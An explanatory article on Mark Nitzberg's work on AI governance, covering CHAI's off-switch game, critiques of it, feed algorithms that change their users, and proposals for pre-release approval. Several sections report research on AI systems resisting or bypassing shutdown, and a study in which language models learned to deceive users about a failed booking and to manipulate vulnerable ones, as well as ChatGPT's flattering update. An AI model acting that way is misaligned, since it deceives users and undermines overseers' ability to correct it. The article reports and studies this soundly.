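# Mark Nitzberg's interviews and talks on AI risk and governance

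## Who Mark Nitzberg is and what record his talks have left

Mark Nitzberg is an American computer scientist who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). He is executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and interim executive director of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a membership body headquartered in Paris. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a widely used AI textbook, is director of CHAI and president of IASEAI.

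Nitzberg began making his public case about AI in *Solomon's Code*, a 2018 book he wrote with the strategy professor Olaf Groth. There and in later articles, talks and interviews, he has argued that engineers should build machines that stay unsure what people want, that companies should test powerful algorithms before releasing them, and that AI needs international institutions.

### From computer vision to Berkeley

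The Wilson Center's *Mark Nitzberg*, a biography from the Washington policy institute, describes Nitzberg as a "stowaway student" at MIT in the early 1980s. His publisher, Simon & Schuster, says he studied AI at MIT, which a reader could easily take to mean he earned a degree there. According to PrivacyTools' *Mark Nitzberg*, an encyclopaedia entry that still carries editors' requests for improvement, his bachelor's degree came from the University of Oregon.

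Nitzberg took his doctorate at Harvard in 1991 under David Mumford, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who had turned to the study of vision. His thesis, *Depth from Overlap*, dealt with how a computer can work out which objects in a picture are in front of others. When a cup stands in front of a book, the book's outline breaks off where it meets the cup, and people conclude without noticing that the book continues behind it. A flat image contains no depth measurement, so a computer has to infer the order of the objects from such interruptions. Nitzberg and Mumford treated this as a minimisation problem. Their program looks for a division of the picture into overlapping regions, ordered from front to back, that leaves as few outlines as possible breaking off unexplained. Where an outline passes behind something, the program extends it along a short, smooth curve. The other thesis advisers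 included Ken Nakayama, a psychologist of vision, and the Wilson Center lists the field of the doctorate as computer vision and human perception.

For the next 25 years he mostly built companies. He was a principal and head of marketing at Viaweb, an early service for setting up online shops. He was founding chief technology officer of RapidCare and of Smartleaf, which makes software for managing investment portfolios. He co-founded Akvo, which works on international development projects, and was founding chief executive of The Blindsight Corporation, which made assistive technology for people with low vision. Amazon bought Blindsight, and Nitzberg then spent a little over two years as director of computer vision products at A9, an Amazon subsidiary. Other biographies also list work at Bell Laboratories and Microsoft.

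Sources disagree on the order of these jobs. The Org's *Mark Nitzberg*, a profile on a site that compiles company staff lists, lists February 2017 as his start date at CHAI. A second profile on The Org puts Amazon at the start of his career and Viaweb at the end, which cannot be right because Yahoo bought Viaweb in 1998 and the Wilson Center places Amazon immediately before Berkeley.

While running CHAI at Berkeley, he has also handled strategic outreach for Berkeley AI Research (BAIR), the university's main AI laboratory, and been affiliated with the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy (BRIE), which studies how technology changes economies and how governments can respond. The Decision Lab's *Mark Nitzberg* lists him as principal and chief scientist at Cambrian.ai, an advisory network whose chief executive is Groth. He comes to questions of regulation as someone who has sold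 AI products and runs a safety centre. That experience makes him a credible witness on how firms develop software, but not an authority on how regulators work, a subject on which he has usually written with others.

### What CHAI and IASEAI do

Russell and a group of other academics founded CHAI in 2016. Its faculty includes Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan of Berkeley and Bart Selman of Cornell. The name refers to AI designed to pursue what people want while remaining uncertain what that is, and so to accept correction. CHAI's research goal, provably beneficial AI, is stricter because it requires a proof, under stated assumptions, that people are better off for using the system. Much depends on those assumptions, since a proof about an idealised user may not hold for a real one.

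Nitzberg runs the organisation, and Russell leads its scientific programme. The Org describes Nitzberg's post as overseeing operations and strategic direction and advising on the policy implications of technology. Russell, Abbeel, Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed the centre's best-known mathematical model, the assistance game. In it, a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences but must learn them from the person's behaviour. When Nitzberg explains this work to an audience, he is presenting his colleagues' research, but he chooses the examples and draws the policy conclusions himself.

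IASEAI is younger and has a different purpose. CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with IASEAI, traces the association's origin to the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Cooperation between governments then slowed, and in May 2024 a steering committee led by Russell began planning a civil-society body to speak for safe and ethical AI. Nitzberg took up the interim post in October 2024, a month before the association incorporated as a nonprofit. It now has more than 2,000 members and affiliated organisations from industry, universities and policy groups. Its work covers community, research, policy and education, and it holds an annual conference, most recently in Paris in February 2026.

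The word "ethical" in the association's name reflects its effort to recruit both researchers who worry about losing control of future systems and researchers who study the harm that present systems do. These two groups have often kept apart, and have sometimes been openly hostile to each other. IASEAI's Council includes Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and society. According to CDAC Network, the Council develops the association's policies and gives strategic guidance, so IASEAI's positions come from a committee with varied views. Nitzberg may well agree with all of them, but we can't assume so just because he holds office there.

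Listings of the association's officers in 2026 still gave Russell as president and Nitzberg as interim executive director, with Loy Sheflott as general manager and Julia Irwin as interim associate executive director. Nitzberg has thus held the interim post for well over a year, alongside his permanent post at CHAI. *Mark Nitzberg*, a contributor page from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, also gives both titles.

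### *Solomon's Code*

Nitzberg's longest published statement on AI and society is *Solomon's Code*, a 2018 book that the publisher later reissued as *The AI Generation*. Quartz, a business news site for which both men have written, describes his co-author, Groth, as a professor of strategy, innovation and economics at Hult International Business School and a visiting scholar at BRIE. Groth is not a computer scientist, and much of the book accordingly covers how different countries and industries are adopting AI. It ends with a proposal for international governance.

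The book's organising idea is that AI changes human values, trust and power, according to SCAI's *Mark Nitzberg* (2025), a contributor's notice from the Singapore Conference on AI. To see how the three differ, suppose a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. Values matter because someone has to decide whether the algorithm should favour repayment, profit or fair access to credit. Trust matters because an applicant who cannot inspect the algorithm needs some reason to rely on its decision. Power matters because the bank now knows far more about the applicant than the applicant knows about the bank, and a firm that supplies the algorithm to fifty banks may have more influence over lending than any one of them.

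The three terms make a thin theory because they don't rank concerns or give guidance when concerns conflict. For example, a government that builds its own AI because it distrusts foreign suppliers also gains power over its citizens. The terms work better as a checklist that keeps discussions of AI from covering only engineering. They also roughly match Nitzberg's later themes. The argument for machines that are unsure of their goals starts from the difficulty of writing values down. Testing before release would give the public grounds for trust, and international institutions are partly a response to the concentration of power in a few companies and states.

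### His known appearances

Nitzberg has left a scattered record, only part of it in his own words. The dated items run from the book to the 2025 Singapore meeting.

| Date | Venue or publication | Subject | Form of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *Solomon's Code*, with Groth | AI and human values, trust and power | Co-written book |
| 2019 | *WIRED*, with Groth and Russell | Testing algorithms before release | Co-written article |
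| 2020 and 2021 | Public talks | Algorithms that change their users | Talks |
| 2022 | *Stay Human*, podcast | Human-compatible AI | Recorded interview, with the organisers' description |
| July 2023 | University of California, Office of the President | Developments in AI | News report; he moderated |
| 26 April 2025 | Singapore Conference on AI | AI safety research | Notice naming him as a contributor |
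| June 2025 | *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | What safety researchers should work on | Collective document |

Recordings of Nitzberg speaking deserve the most weight, because they show what he chose to emphasise and how he answered when pressed. The 2022 podcast is the most useful of them, but the hosts wrote the description that accompanies it, the Artificiality Institute's *Mark Nitzberg*. The description opens with the harm that AI does and with large platforms using people's data to increase their profits. This explains why the hosts invited him, but it shouldn't be quoted as his view of the technology companies.

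Nitzberg co-wrote the *WIRED* article and the book, so he can fairly be held to what they argue, but readers cannot separate his share from his co-authors'. This matters most for the *WIRED* article, since Russell has made similar arguments under his own name. The problem grows with the number of contributors. *The Singapore Consensus*, which came out of the April 2025 conference, sets out priorities that a large group of researchers could agree on. Such a document tends to leave out whatever its contributors disputed, so it is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks is most urgent.

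Organisers' notices and news reports rank last, though they are good evidence that an event took place. For example, UC Tech News' *UC Office of the President and leaders from Amazon, Google, and Microsoft* describes a 90-minute lunch panel in July 2023 that Van Williams, the university's chief information officer, arranged for its senior administrators. The panellists were Americo Carvalho of Amazon, Jaron Lanier of Microsoft and Pratap Ramamurthy of Google. Nitzberg chaired, and the opinions in such a session are mainly the panellists'. The meeting still shows that, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, a large public university chose him to lead a discussion between its administrators and the companies selling them AI.

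Nitzberg's SCAI and FAR.AI biographies both call him an adviser to government and industry, and both credit him, in identical words, with technology ventures "applying AI in health care, finance, education and development aid". They seem to draw on a single text, probably one that he or his office supplied, so they don't independently confirm each other. Neither biography names a government he has advised or describes the advice he gave.

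Nitzberg's fullest statements date from 2018 to 2022, when most people encountered AI as a recommendation feed, a voice assistant or a credit score. From 2023 onwards, as chatbots and then AI agents came into everyday use, he appears mainly as a moderator, a contributor to a group document and an officer of an association. His older arguments may apply to the newer systems, some perhaps with more force, but most of the evidence for that has to come from other people.

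## Human-compatible AI and the danger of a fixed objective

On 15 May 2022 Nitzberg spent 54 minutes discussing CHAI's work with Helen and Dave Edwards, hosts of the podcast *Stay Human*, then named Artificiality. The only text available is the Artificiality Institute's episode summary, which lists the subjects but not his answers. They discussed CHAI's aim of turning AI research towards provably beneficial systems, why such systems are hard to build, how people vary in their thinking and preferences, and a parallel between the objectives engineers give AI and the OKRs managers give staff.

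OKR stands for "objectives and key results", a method in which a company sets a broad objective and tracks it with a few measurable results. Suppose a software firm wants satisfied customers and measures how quickly its support staff close complaints. Staff can meet the target by closing complaints they haven't resolved. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) similarly compares giving a machine a goal to writing an employment contract, which can't cover every situation. The parallel is limited because the support worker knows what the firm really wants and can tell a manager that the target is silly. A simple optimising program lacks this background knowledge, while a modern language model has a good deal of it, so the comparison suits older systems better.

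### The argument and its premises

The case against a fixed objective is mainly the work of Russell and his CHAI colleagues. It has four premises:

1. The goals people write down leave out things they care about.
2. A capable system pursues the goal it has, omissions included.
3. A shutdown or a change of goal would stop the system from achieving that goal, so it has a reason to resist correction.
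4. A system that is unsure of the goal, and treats people's reactions as evidence about it, loses that reason.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell sums up the remedy in three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Few people dispute the first premise. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot that this would include his food. A recommender system that maximises clicks has a similarly incomplete objective. Russell expects the problem to grow as AI moves into real-world settings, where nobody can specify an objective completely.

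The second and third premises need more care. Russell's slogan for them is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine needs no survival instinct to avoid shutdown, only a task that shutdown would interrupt. Three theorems in *The shutdown problem* (2024) support this worry, suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. But these results concern agents that rank outcomes and choose accordingly. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts that picture for the sake of argument but concedes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to it. The third premise is therefore a conditional claim about goal-directed systems, and testing is needed to establish how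 far it applies to a given product.

### The off-switch game

CHAI's researchers defend the fourth premise with the mathematics of the assistance game, in which the person and the machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter, usually written θ, that only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises those probabilities as it observes the person. Its reward depends on the true θ, so it gains nothing by merely appearing helpful.

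In the off-switch game, a very small assistance game, a machine can take a particular action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Machine's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
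| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who always judges rightly | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The machine does better by deferring because the person blocks its bad actions. It doesn't need a rule requiring it to obey, since leaving the off switch alone is the best way to achieve its objective.

If the person blocks good actions and approves bad ones at rate e, deferring yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. That beats acting at once only when e is below 0.4. If the person decides by coin toss, deferring yields 1, and the machine does better by acting on its own guess.

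The threshold of 0.4 is also the machine's chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the machine leans towards acting, deferring is better only if the person errs less often than the machine would. A machine that is 99% sure defers only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time. This is awkward for the theory, because a capable machine that keeps learning about someone will presumably grow more confident.

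Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. With a person who always judges rightly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the machine gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. For a person who makes mistakes, they assume the machine's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to defer is then

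Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π′ measures how sharply the person's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, and C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and the person's good judgement. The second is what the machine would expect to lose if the overruling were random, as when lightning cuts the power. Their example of a negative result is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool: the car knows its task, the toddler doesn't, and giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

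Designers also cannot simply make the machine as uncertain as possible. In the same paper's simulations, more uncertainty strengthened the machine's incentive to defer but eventually made the machine less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. In the model, the person's decision is also the machine's only source of information. The researchers acknowledge that with another source, a machine might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

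### Ways the incentive can fail

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) was an early attack on the fourth premise. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games. In the paper's example, the machine is uncertain about θ but has a bug elsewhere. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with even odds, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the machine score the −50 as +54. In 5% of cases the bug and the bad value coincide, and the machine takes the risky action whatever the person orders. Those cases contribute −2.5 to the expected value, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, no human strategy can make the total positive.

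Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty scoring rates the risky path higher for either value of θ. The machine is uncertain about θ, but the error is in the scoring. When Carey instead hard-codes obedience to shutdown, the person can secure an average of 0.9, though even that fails if the machine can find a route that avoids the button. Carey concludes that it is worth seeking shutdown mechanisms that depend on one small, verified component rather than on the machine's whole model being correct. I find no easy answer to this, since people want an off switch precisely for times when something else has gone wrong.

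Neth, who presented his work at CHAI's own annual workshop, objects on different grounds. He argues that a machine may not value learning at all. An agent built to give extra weight to worst cases will sometimes avoid information because it could be misleading. Exact probabilistic updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic agent can't be certain it will learn correctly from what it observes.

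His other point is that the risk of a misleading answer can make a machine better off not asking people what they want. In one example, a machine is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and it believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If the chance that she misspeaks, lies or deceives herself, and so gives a misleading answer, is more than about 1.2%, the machine does better by booking without asking.

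The threshold is so low because the machine estimates the average harm from a bad booking at only 5. If the bad outcomes had averaged −200, the same calculation would have the machine defer until Alice misled it about a third of the time. This gives Russell's side some support, since deference is most robust when the machine estimates that a mistake would be terrible. But it depends on that estimate, so Carey's problem of a machine with a faulty estimate of the harm still applies.

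Neth also answers two objections from referees. The first is that a machine *should* ignore a person who is misleading it. Neth replies that this is reasonable only if the machine's starting beliefs are sensible, and the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to get those right. The second is that failures would be rare. He replies that one irreversible mistake may be enough, and that misleading signals are common anyway. He sees a dilemma for provably beneficial AI, because strong assumptions yield interesting proofs about machines that may never exist, while weak assumptions cover real machines but prove little. *Human Control* (2023) illustrates the problem with strong assumptions. It proves that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should, on conditions that include the person never requesting an unnecessary shutdown and the agent knowing what the person has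 observed.

Assuming a constant rate e may also understate human error. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people using decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so reject the machine's advice when it would help most. He concludes that people who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to defer to AI, the reverse of what Russell wants. But his evidence is about taking advice, and people who are bad at judging when to reject a diagnosis may still be good at noticing that a machine is doing damage.

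A machine may have reason to avoid being switched off even when the person overseeing it never errs. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a CHAI paper co-authored by Russell, drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new; new code is worth −5 on the old system and 5 on the new.

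If the machine always asks, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The pair averages 7/4 if the machine instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Bypassing the person is good for her here, which shows that serving a person's interests and always accepting shutdown are separate properties. The researchers also prove that giving the person more information or allowing limited communication, both obvious repairs, sometimes makes the machine defer less.

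### Whether preferences are the right thing to learn

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that most alignment research treats people as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, treats maximising expected utility as the standard of rationality, and asks machines to satisfy one person's preferences or the sum of many people's. They reject all three positions as a general foundation for alignment.

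Part of their objection is that behaviour alone can't separate people's preferences from their systematic mistakes. People fear losses more than they value equal gains, for example, and change their choices when someone rewords the options. The usual model instead treats mistakes as random, with serious ones rarer than minor ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that even a bias towards simpler explanations can't rule out the absurd hypothesis that a person is trying to thwart their own preferences.

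They also doubt that a single scale can represent what people value. Someone choosing between a job abroad and caring for a parent may have no common measure for the two, and may form a preference only while deciding. Once formed, preferences change with time and context. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends this criticism to methods in which machines learn objectives cooperatively and under uncertainty, because these methods still assume one objective whose authority never changes. In the formal assistance game, for example, the machine is uncertain about the objective θ, but θ keeps its initial value throughout.

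Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards suited to a system's role, which the people affected would negotiate. An AI tutor would follow the standards of good tutoring even when a pupil would prefer to have the answers. A defender of Russell can reply that such standards are also written goals and will have omissions too. The paper acknowledges that Russell had already named preference change, conflicts between people and the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour as open problems. The disagreement is largely over whether to repair the preference model or replace it, and Zhi-Xuan has since co-written work that builds on assistance games.

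### From small games to working assistants

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny settings, with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), from a Berkeley group that includes Russell and Dragan, studies a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Both players earn a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

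PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed because most of the assistant's guesses were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan.

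In tests with a simulated builder, the assistant, AssistanceZero, built about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3% and saved only a few actions. Sixteen people then built houses under each condition. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. When a participant broke one misplaced block, AssistanceZero often removed the others like it.

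That is evidence that a machine can learn from correction while unsure of the goal. It doesn't show how the machine would respond to being shut down, because the assistant had no off switch. The comparison is also limited because the researchers judged full training on human feedback too hard to apply to the game, so the imitator represents only the first stage of that training.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), which Zhi-Xuan co-wrote, applies the idea to language models. Its method, REVOIR, has a model list several things a user might mean and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. The model then simulates the answers to a possible question, estimates how much they would improve the result, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the bother to the user. In a household planning test, REVOIR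 satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, REVOIR often acted first.

Together, these results rebut the old complaint that assistance games work only on toy problems. They don't show whether the approach can be used to train a leading general-purpose model. REVOIR involves no training, and language models simulated its users.

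### How developers train leading models in 2026

Developers still rely mainly on other methods. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes training on preference data as the dominant technical approach. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. Variants skip the second model or use an AI to make the comparisons.

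RLHF partly meets the first premise, because nobody has to write the goal down. But once training on the predicted scores begins, those scores work much like a fixed objective that omits whatever the raters missed. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that raters can reward an answer that merely looks good, and that scoring one reply at a time discourages a model from asking what the user meant. *Position* (2026) likewise links RLHF to flattery and deception. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length generally asked fewer clarifying questions as they spent more effort on reasoning.

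Laidlaw and colleagues sketch an alternative in which one language model plays a user with a hidden task, the assistant has to work out the task over a whole conversation, and another model judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the user, though it might still get one if it fooled the judge.

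## Algorithms that change their users, and the case for approval before release

A feed that maximises clicks has a fixed objective that leaves out how the clicking affects the reader. Groth, Nitzberg and Russell based a proposal for regulation on this omission in *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials*, which *WIRED* published in August 2019. The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. CHAI's notice about the article, *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), credits only Nitzberg and Groth. According to the notice, the article blames adaptive news feeds and bots that amplify targeted messages for a rise in political radicalism.

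### How a feed can gain by changing its readers

A feed algorithm can get more clicks by finding stories that suit a reader's tastes, or by changing those tastes, since they respond to what people read. If tastes were settled, as people usually assume, more clicks would mean a better match between stories and reader. Someone with narrow, strong tastes is easier to predict than someone whose interests vary from day to day, so the changes that increase clicks most are likely to make tastes narrower and stronger.

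Suppose a reader with mixed interests clicks on 30% of the varied stories a feed shows her and 20% of the partisan ones. After 20 partisan stories in a row, her tastes change, and from then on she clicks on 60% of partisan stories.

| What the feed shows | Clicks on the first 20 stories | Clicks on the next 80 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied stories throughout | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Partisan stories throughout | 4 | 48 | 52 |

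This is a preference shift, in which a system meant to serve users changes what they want. It can happen without anyone at the company intending it. The company's metrics improve, and if asked afterward, the reader may well say she likes her feed.

In this example, a system would find the partisan strategy only if it counted later clicks, as reinforcement learning can. A system that picks each story for its chance of an immediate click would never start showing this reader partisan stories, because 30% beats 20%. The partisan strategy loses two clicks over the first 20 stories and earns them back only by the 27th. CHAI's notice specifies reinforcement learning, and YouTube's engineers had described using it in their recommender by 2019, but much commercial ranking at the time only predicted the next click, like or comment. Such a feed can still change people by accident, if partisan stories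 happen to get slightly more clicks from the start, but its objective doesn't reward giving up clicks now in order to change them.

### The remedy and two later talks

The remedy borrows the sequence of a drug trial:

1. A public body gets authority over algorithms like the FDA's authority over medicines.
2. Set triggers, such as the number of people an algorithm will reach, decide which products need review.
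3. The developer simulates the algorithm's effects on society before any member of the public uses it.
4. A small group of users tries it while researchers watch for harm.
5. The body allows general release if the results are acceptable.

This kind of pre-release approval would mainly shift the burden of proof to companies. A company would have to produce evidence of safety before launch, whereas researchers now have to produce evidence of harm afterwards, often without access to the company's data.

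Nitzberg spoke on related themes at two universities. On 30 January 2020 he appeared at the University of California, Davis, with Hemant Bhargava, a professor of technology management, in a session recorded at 78 minutes. Davis Media Access' *Artificial Intelligence or Sophisticated Mimicry* (2020) is subtitled "The Business and Ethics of Automated Systems". The title raises the question of whether a program that reproduces human-looking output has any intelligence. The answer hardly matters for preference shift, since the feed in the example can make a reader more partisan without understanding politics.

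The second talk took place on 31 March 2021. American University's advance notice, *Digital Cons* (2021), advertised a tour of AI's effects "focusing on the dangers and negatives", with comments by the law professor Ken Anderson. Its biography of Nitzberg describes him as primarily concerned with AI governance and with harm from the "unchecked power of dominant digital platform companies". This is fair evidence of how he presented his priorities in 2021, though it doesn't show what he told the audience.

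### What experiments on real feeds have found

The largest test, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), was published a year after the *WIRED* article. The researchers worked with Meta during the 2020 US election. For three months they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for randomly chosen users, in samples of 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. But their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

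A companion experiment gave a similar result. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut what 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes they had chosen in advance (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

These results count against the simple claim that feeds had radicalised the public, but they are weaker evidence against preference shift. The participants had used ranked feeds for years, so the experiments tested whether three months without the algorithm would undo its effects. Their friends also kept the ordinary feed and went on posting whatever it rewarded. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, added that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the algorithm being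 tested probably showed users less misinformation than usual.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of turning the algorithm on and off. In 2023 they randomly assigned about 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used the site more and moved towards conservative positions on several questions, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was turned off. Neither switch significantly changed party identification or hostility between parties.

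That asymmetry is the best evidence so far for Nitzberg's side. It may explain how the Meta experiments could find no effect even if ranked feeds had changed people earlier. The lasting change was in whom users chose to follow, which is close to a change in taste. But the evidence comes from one platform under one owner, and a change of opinion on Ukraine falls far short of radicalism.

Other researchers have altered the content of a feed directly. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Over ten days, 1,256 participants used a browser extension in which a language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension moved those posts down the feed for some people and up for others. Feelings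 towards the other party warmed in the first group and cooled in the second, by about two points on a 100-point scale, which is roughly how much Americans as a whole had changed in three years.

The extension, however, was not designed to maximize clicks. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), a Berkeley study by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, compared what Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people with what a chronological feed would have shown them. Of the political tweets the ranking chose, 46% expressed hostility to the other side, against 38% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them.

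Together, these experiments show that ranking by engagement promotes hostile posts and that hostile posts make people somewhat more hostile. None of them measured whether users became easier to predict, or whether a platform earned more clicks as a result, so that part of the 2019 argument remains plausible but untested.

### From feeds to chatbots

The argument now also applies to chatbots, because developers can train them directly on users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), a group that included CHAI's Dragan, trained models this way with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one setting, a booking system returned an error, and the model learned to tell the user that the booking had gone through. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving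 properly with everyone else. The researchers then used a second model to filter out bad conversations during training. This helped in some settings but produced subtler manipulation in others.

The 2% result is a problem for any regulator who relies on averages, because a trial of 200 people would include about four vulnerable users, and their experience would barely affect the overall score. The users in the study were language models, however, so it shows what training can produce but not how often this happens in real products.

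In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. Before release, a small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The update had therefore passed something like the fourth step of the *WIRED* proposal, which shows that a small trial protects people only if it measures something other than whether they are pleased.

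### Why ordinary rule-checking fails

Nitzberg returned to regulation in *When code isn't law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025; first published online in 2024), written with Russell and the political scientist Brian Judge. The paper starts from a technical obstacle to regulating deep learning. Regulators normally compare a product with a written rule. In conventional software, a programmer has written the lines that, say, calculate a borrower's interest, and an inspector can find them and check them against the law. A deep learning system consists of a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted, and no particular number contains its policy on lending or on dangerous chemistry. In the article's terms, such systems cannot be "directly analyzed, specified, or audited against regulations".

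An inspector can still test behaviour, but testing only samples it. Even if a model answers 10,000 questions acceptably, the next may differ in a way nobody thought to try, and users who want a harmful answer will look for such questions.

The three writers still want to keep the expert-agency model, which they credit with success in aviation and nuclear power. They recommend containing the risks of current systems while funding research on designs whose safety can be proved. CHAI's *When Code Isn’t Law* (2024) says this will probably require one consolidated authority, licences, compulsory disclosure of training data and modelling, formal verification and the power to intervene quickly.

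Each of these addresses a different weakness. A licence lets the authority refuse a product when the evidence is poor, without first proving that someone broke a rule. Disclosure gives it information that no outside test can recover, such as whether a company trained its chatbot on users' ratings. Rapid intervention deals with failures that appear only after release.

Formal verification, the most ambitious item, means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property for every permitted input, which would avoid the problem of testing only a sample. But someone has to state the property precisely. "Do not manipulate the user" is too vague, unlike "never send data outside this network," which is a candidate. CHAI itself argues against fixed objectives because people are bad at writing down what they want. Verification therefore looks more useful for a few firm prohibitions than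 for the harm that started this argument in 2019.

The two articles also rely on different precedents, aviation and drug approval. Engineers can calculate from an aircraft's structure when a wing will fail. Doctors have often used medicines for decades without knowing how they work, and the FDA approves drugs largely on the results of trials. The drug comparison therefore suits today's opaque models better, while the aviation comparison describes the systems that CHAI hopes somebody will build.

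### Objections to the drug analogy

The case for trials also applies to algorithms that don't run feeds. In *We should test AI the way the FDA tests medicines* (Harvard Business Review, 2021), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues for randomised trials because predictive algorithms treat correlation as causation and can make their own predictions come true. For example, an algorithm that denies credit to people it rates as risky may push them into the default it predicted. A randomised trial could reveal this, because some people with the same risk score would get the loan.

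Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power over medicines, is more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell identify several ways approval regulation fits advanced AI poorly. The product is harder to define than a drug, which is a fixed molecule with a label, because developers keep updating a model and other firms build it into their own products. The harms are too uncertain for anyone to assign them sensible probabilities, and they can spread to people who never used the product.

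The first point has a partial answer. The FDA already lets makers of medical devices that contain AI submit a plan for future changes and then make those changes without a new application. A regulator could do the same for a feed and require a new review only when a company changes what the algorithm optimises. Responsibility shared among several firms is harder to handle, because the company that trains a model may not know what its customers will do with it.

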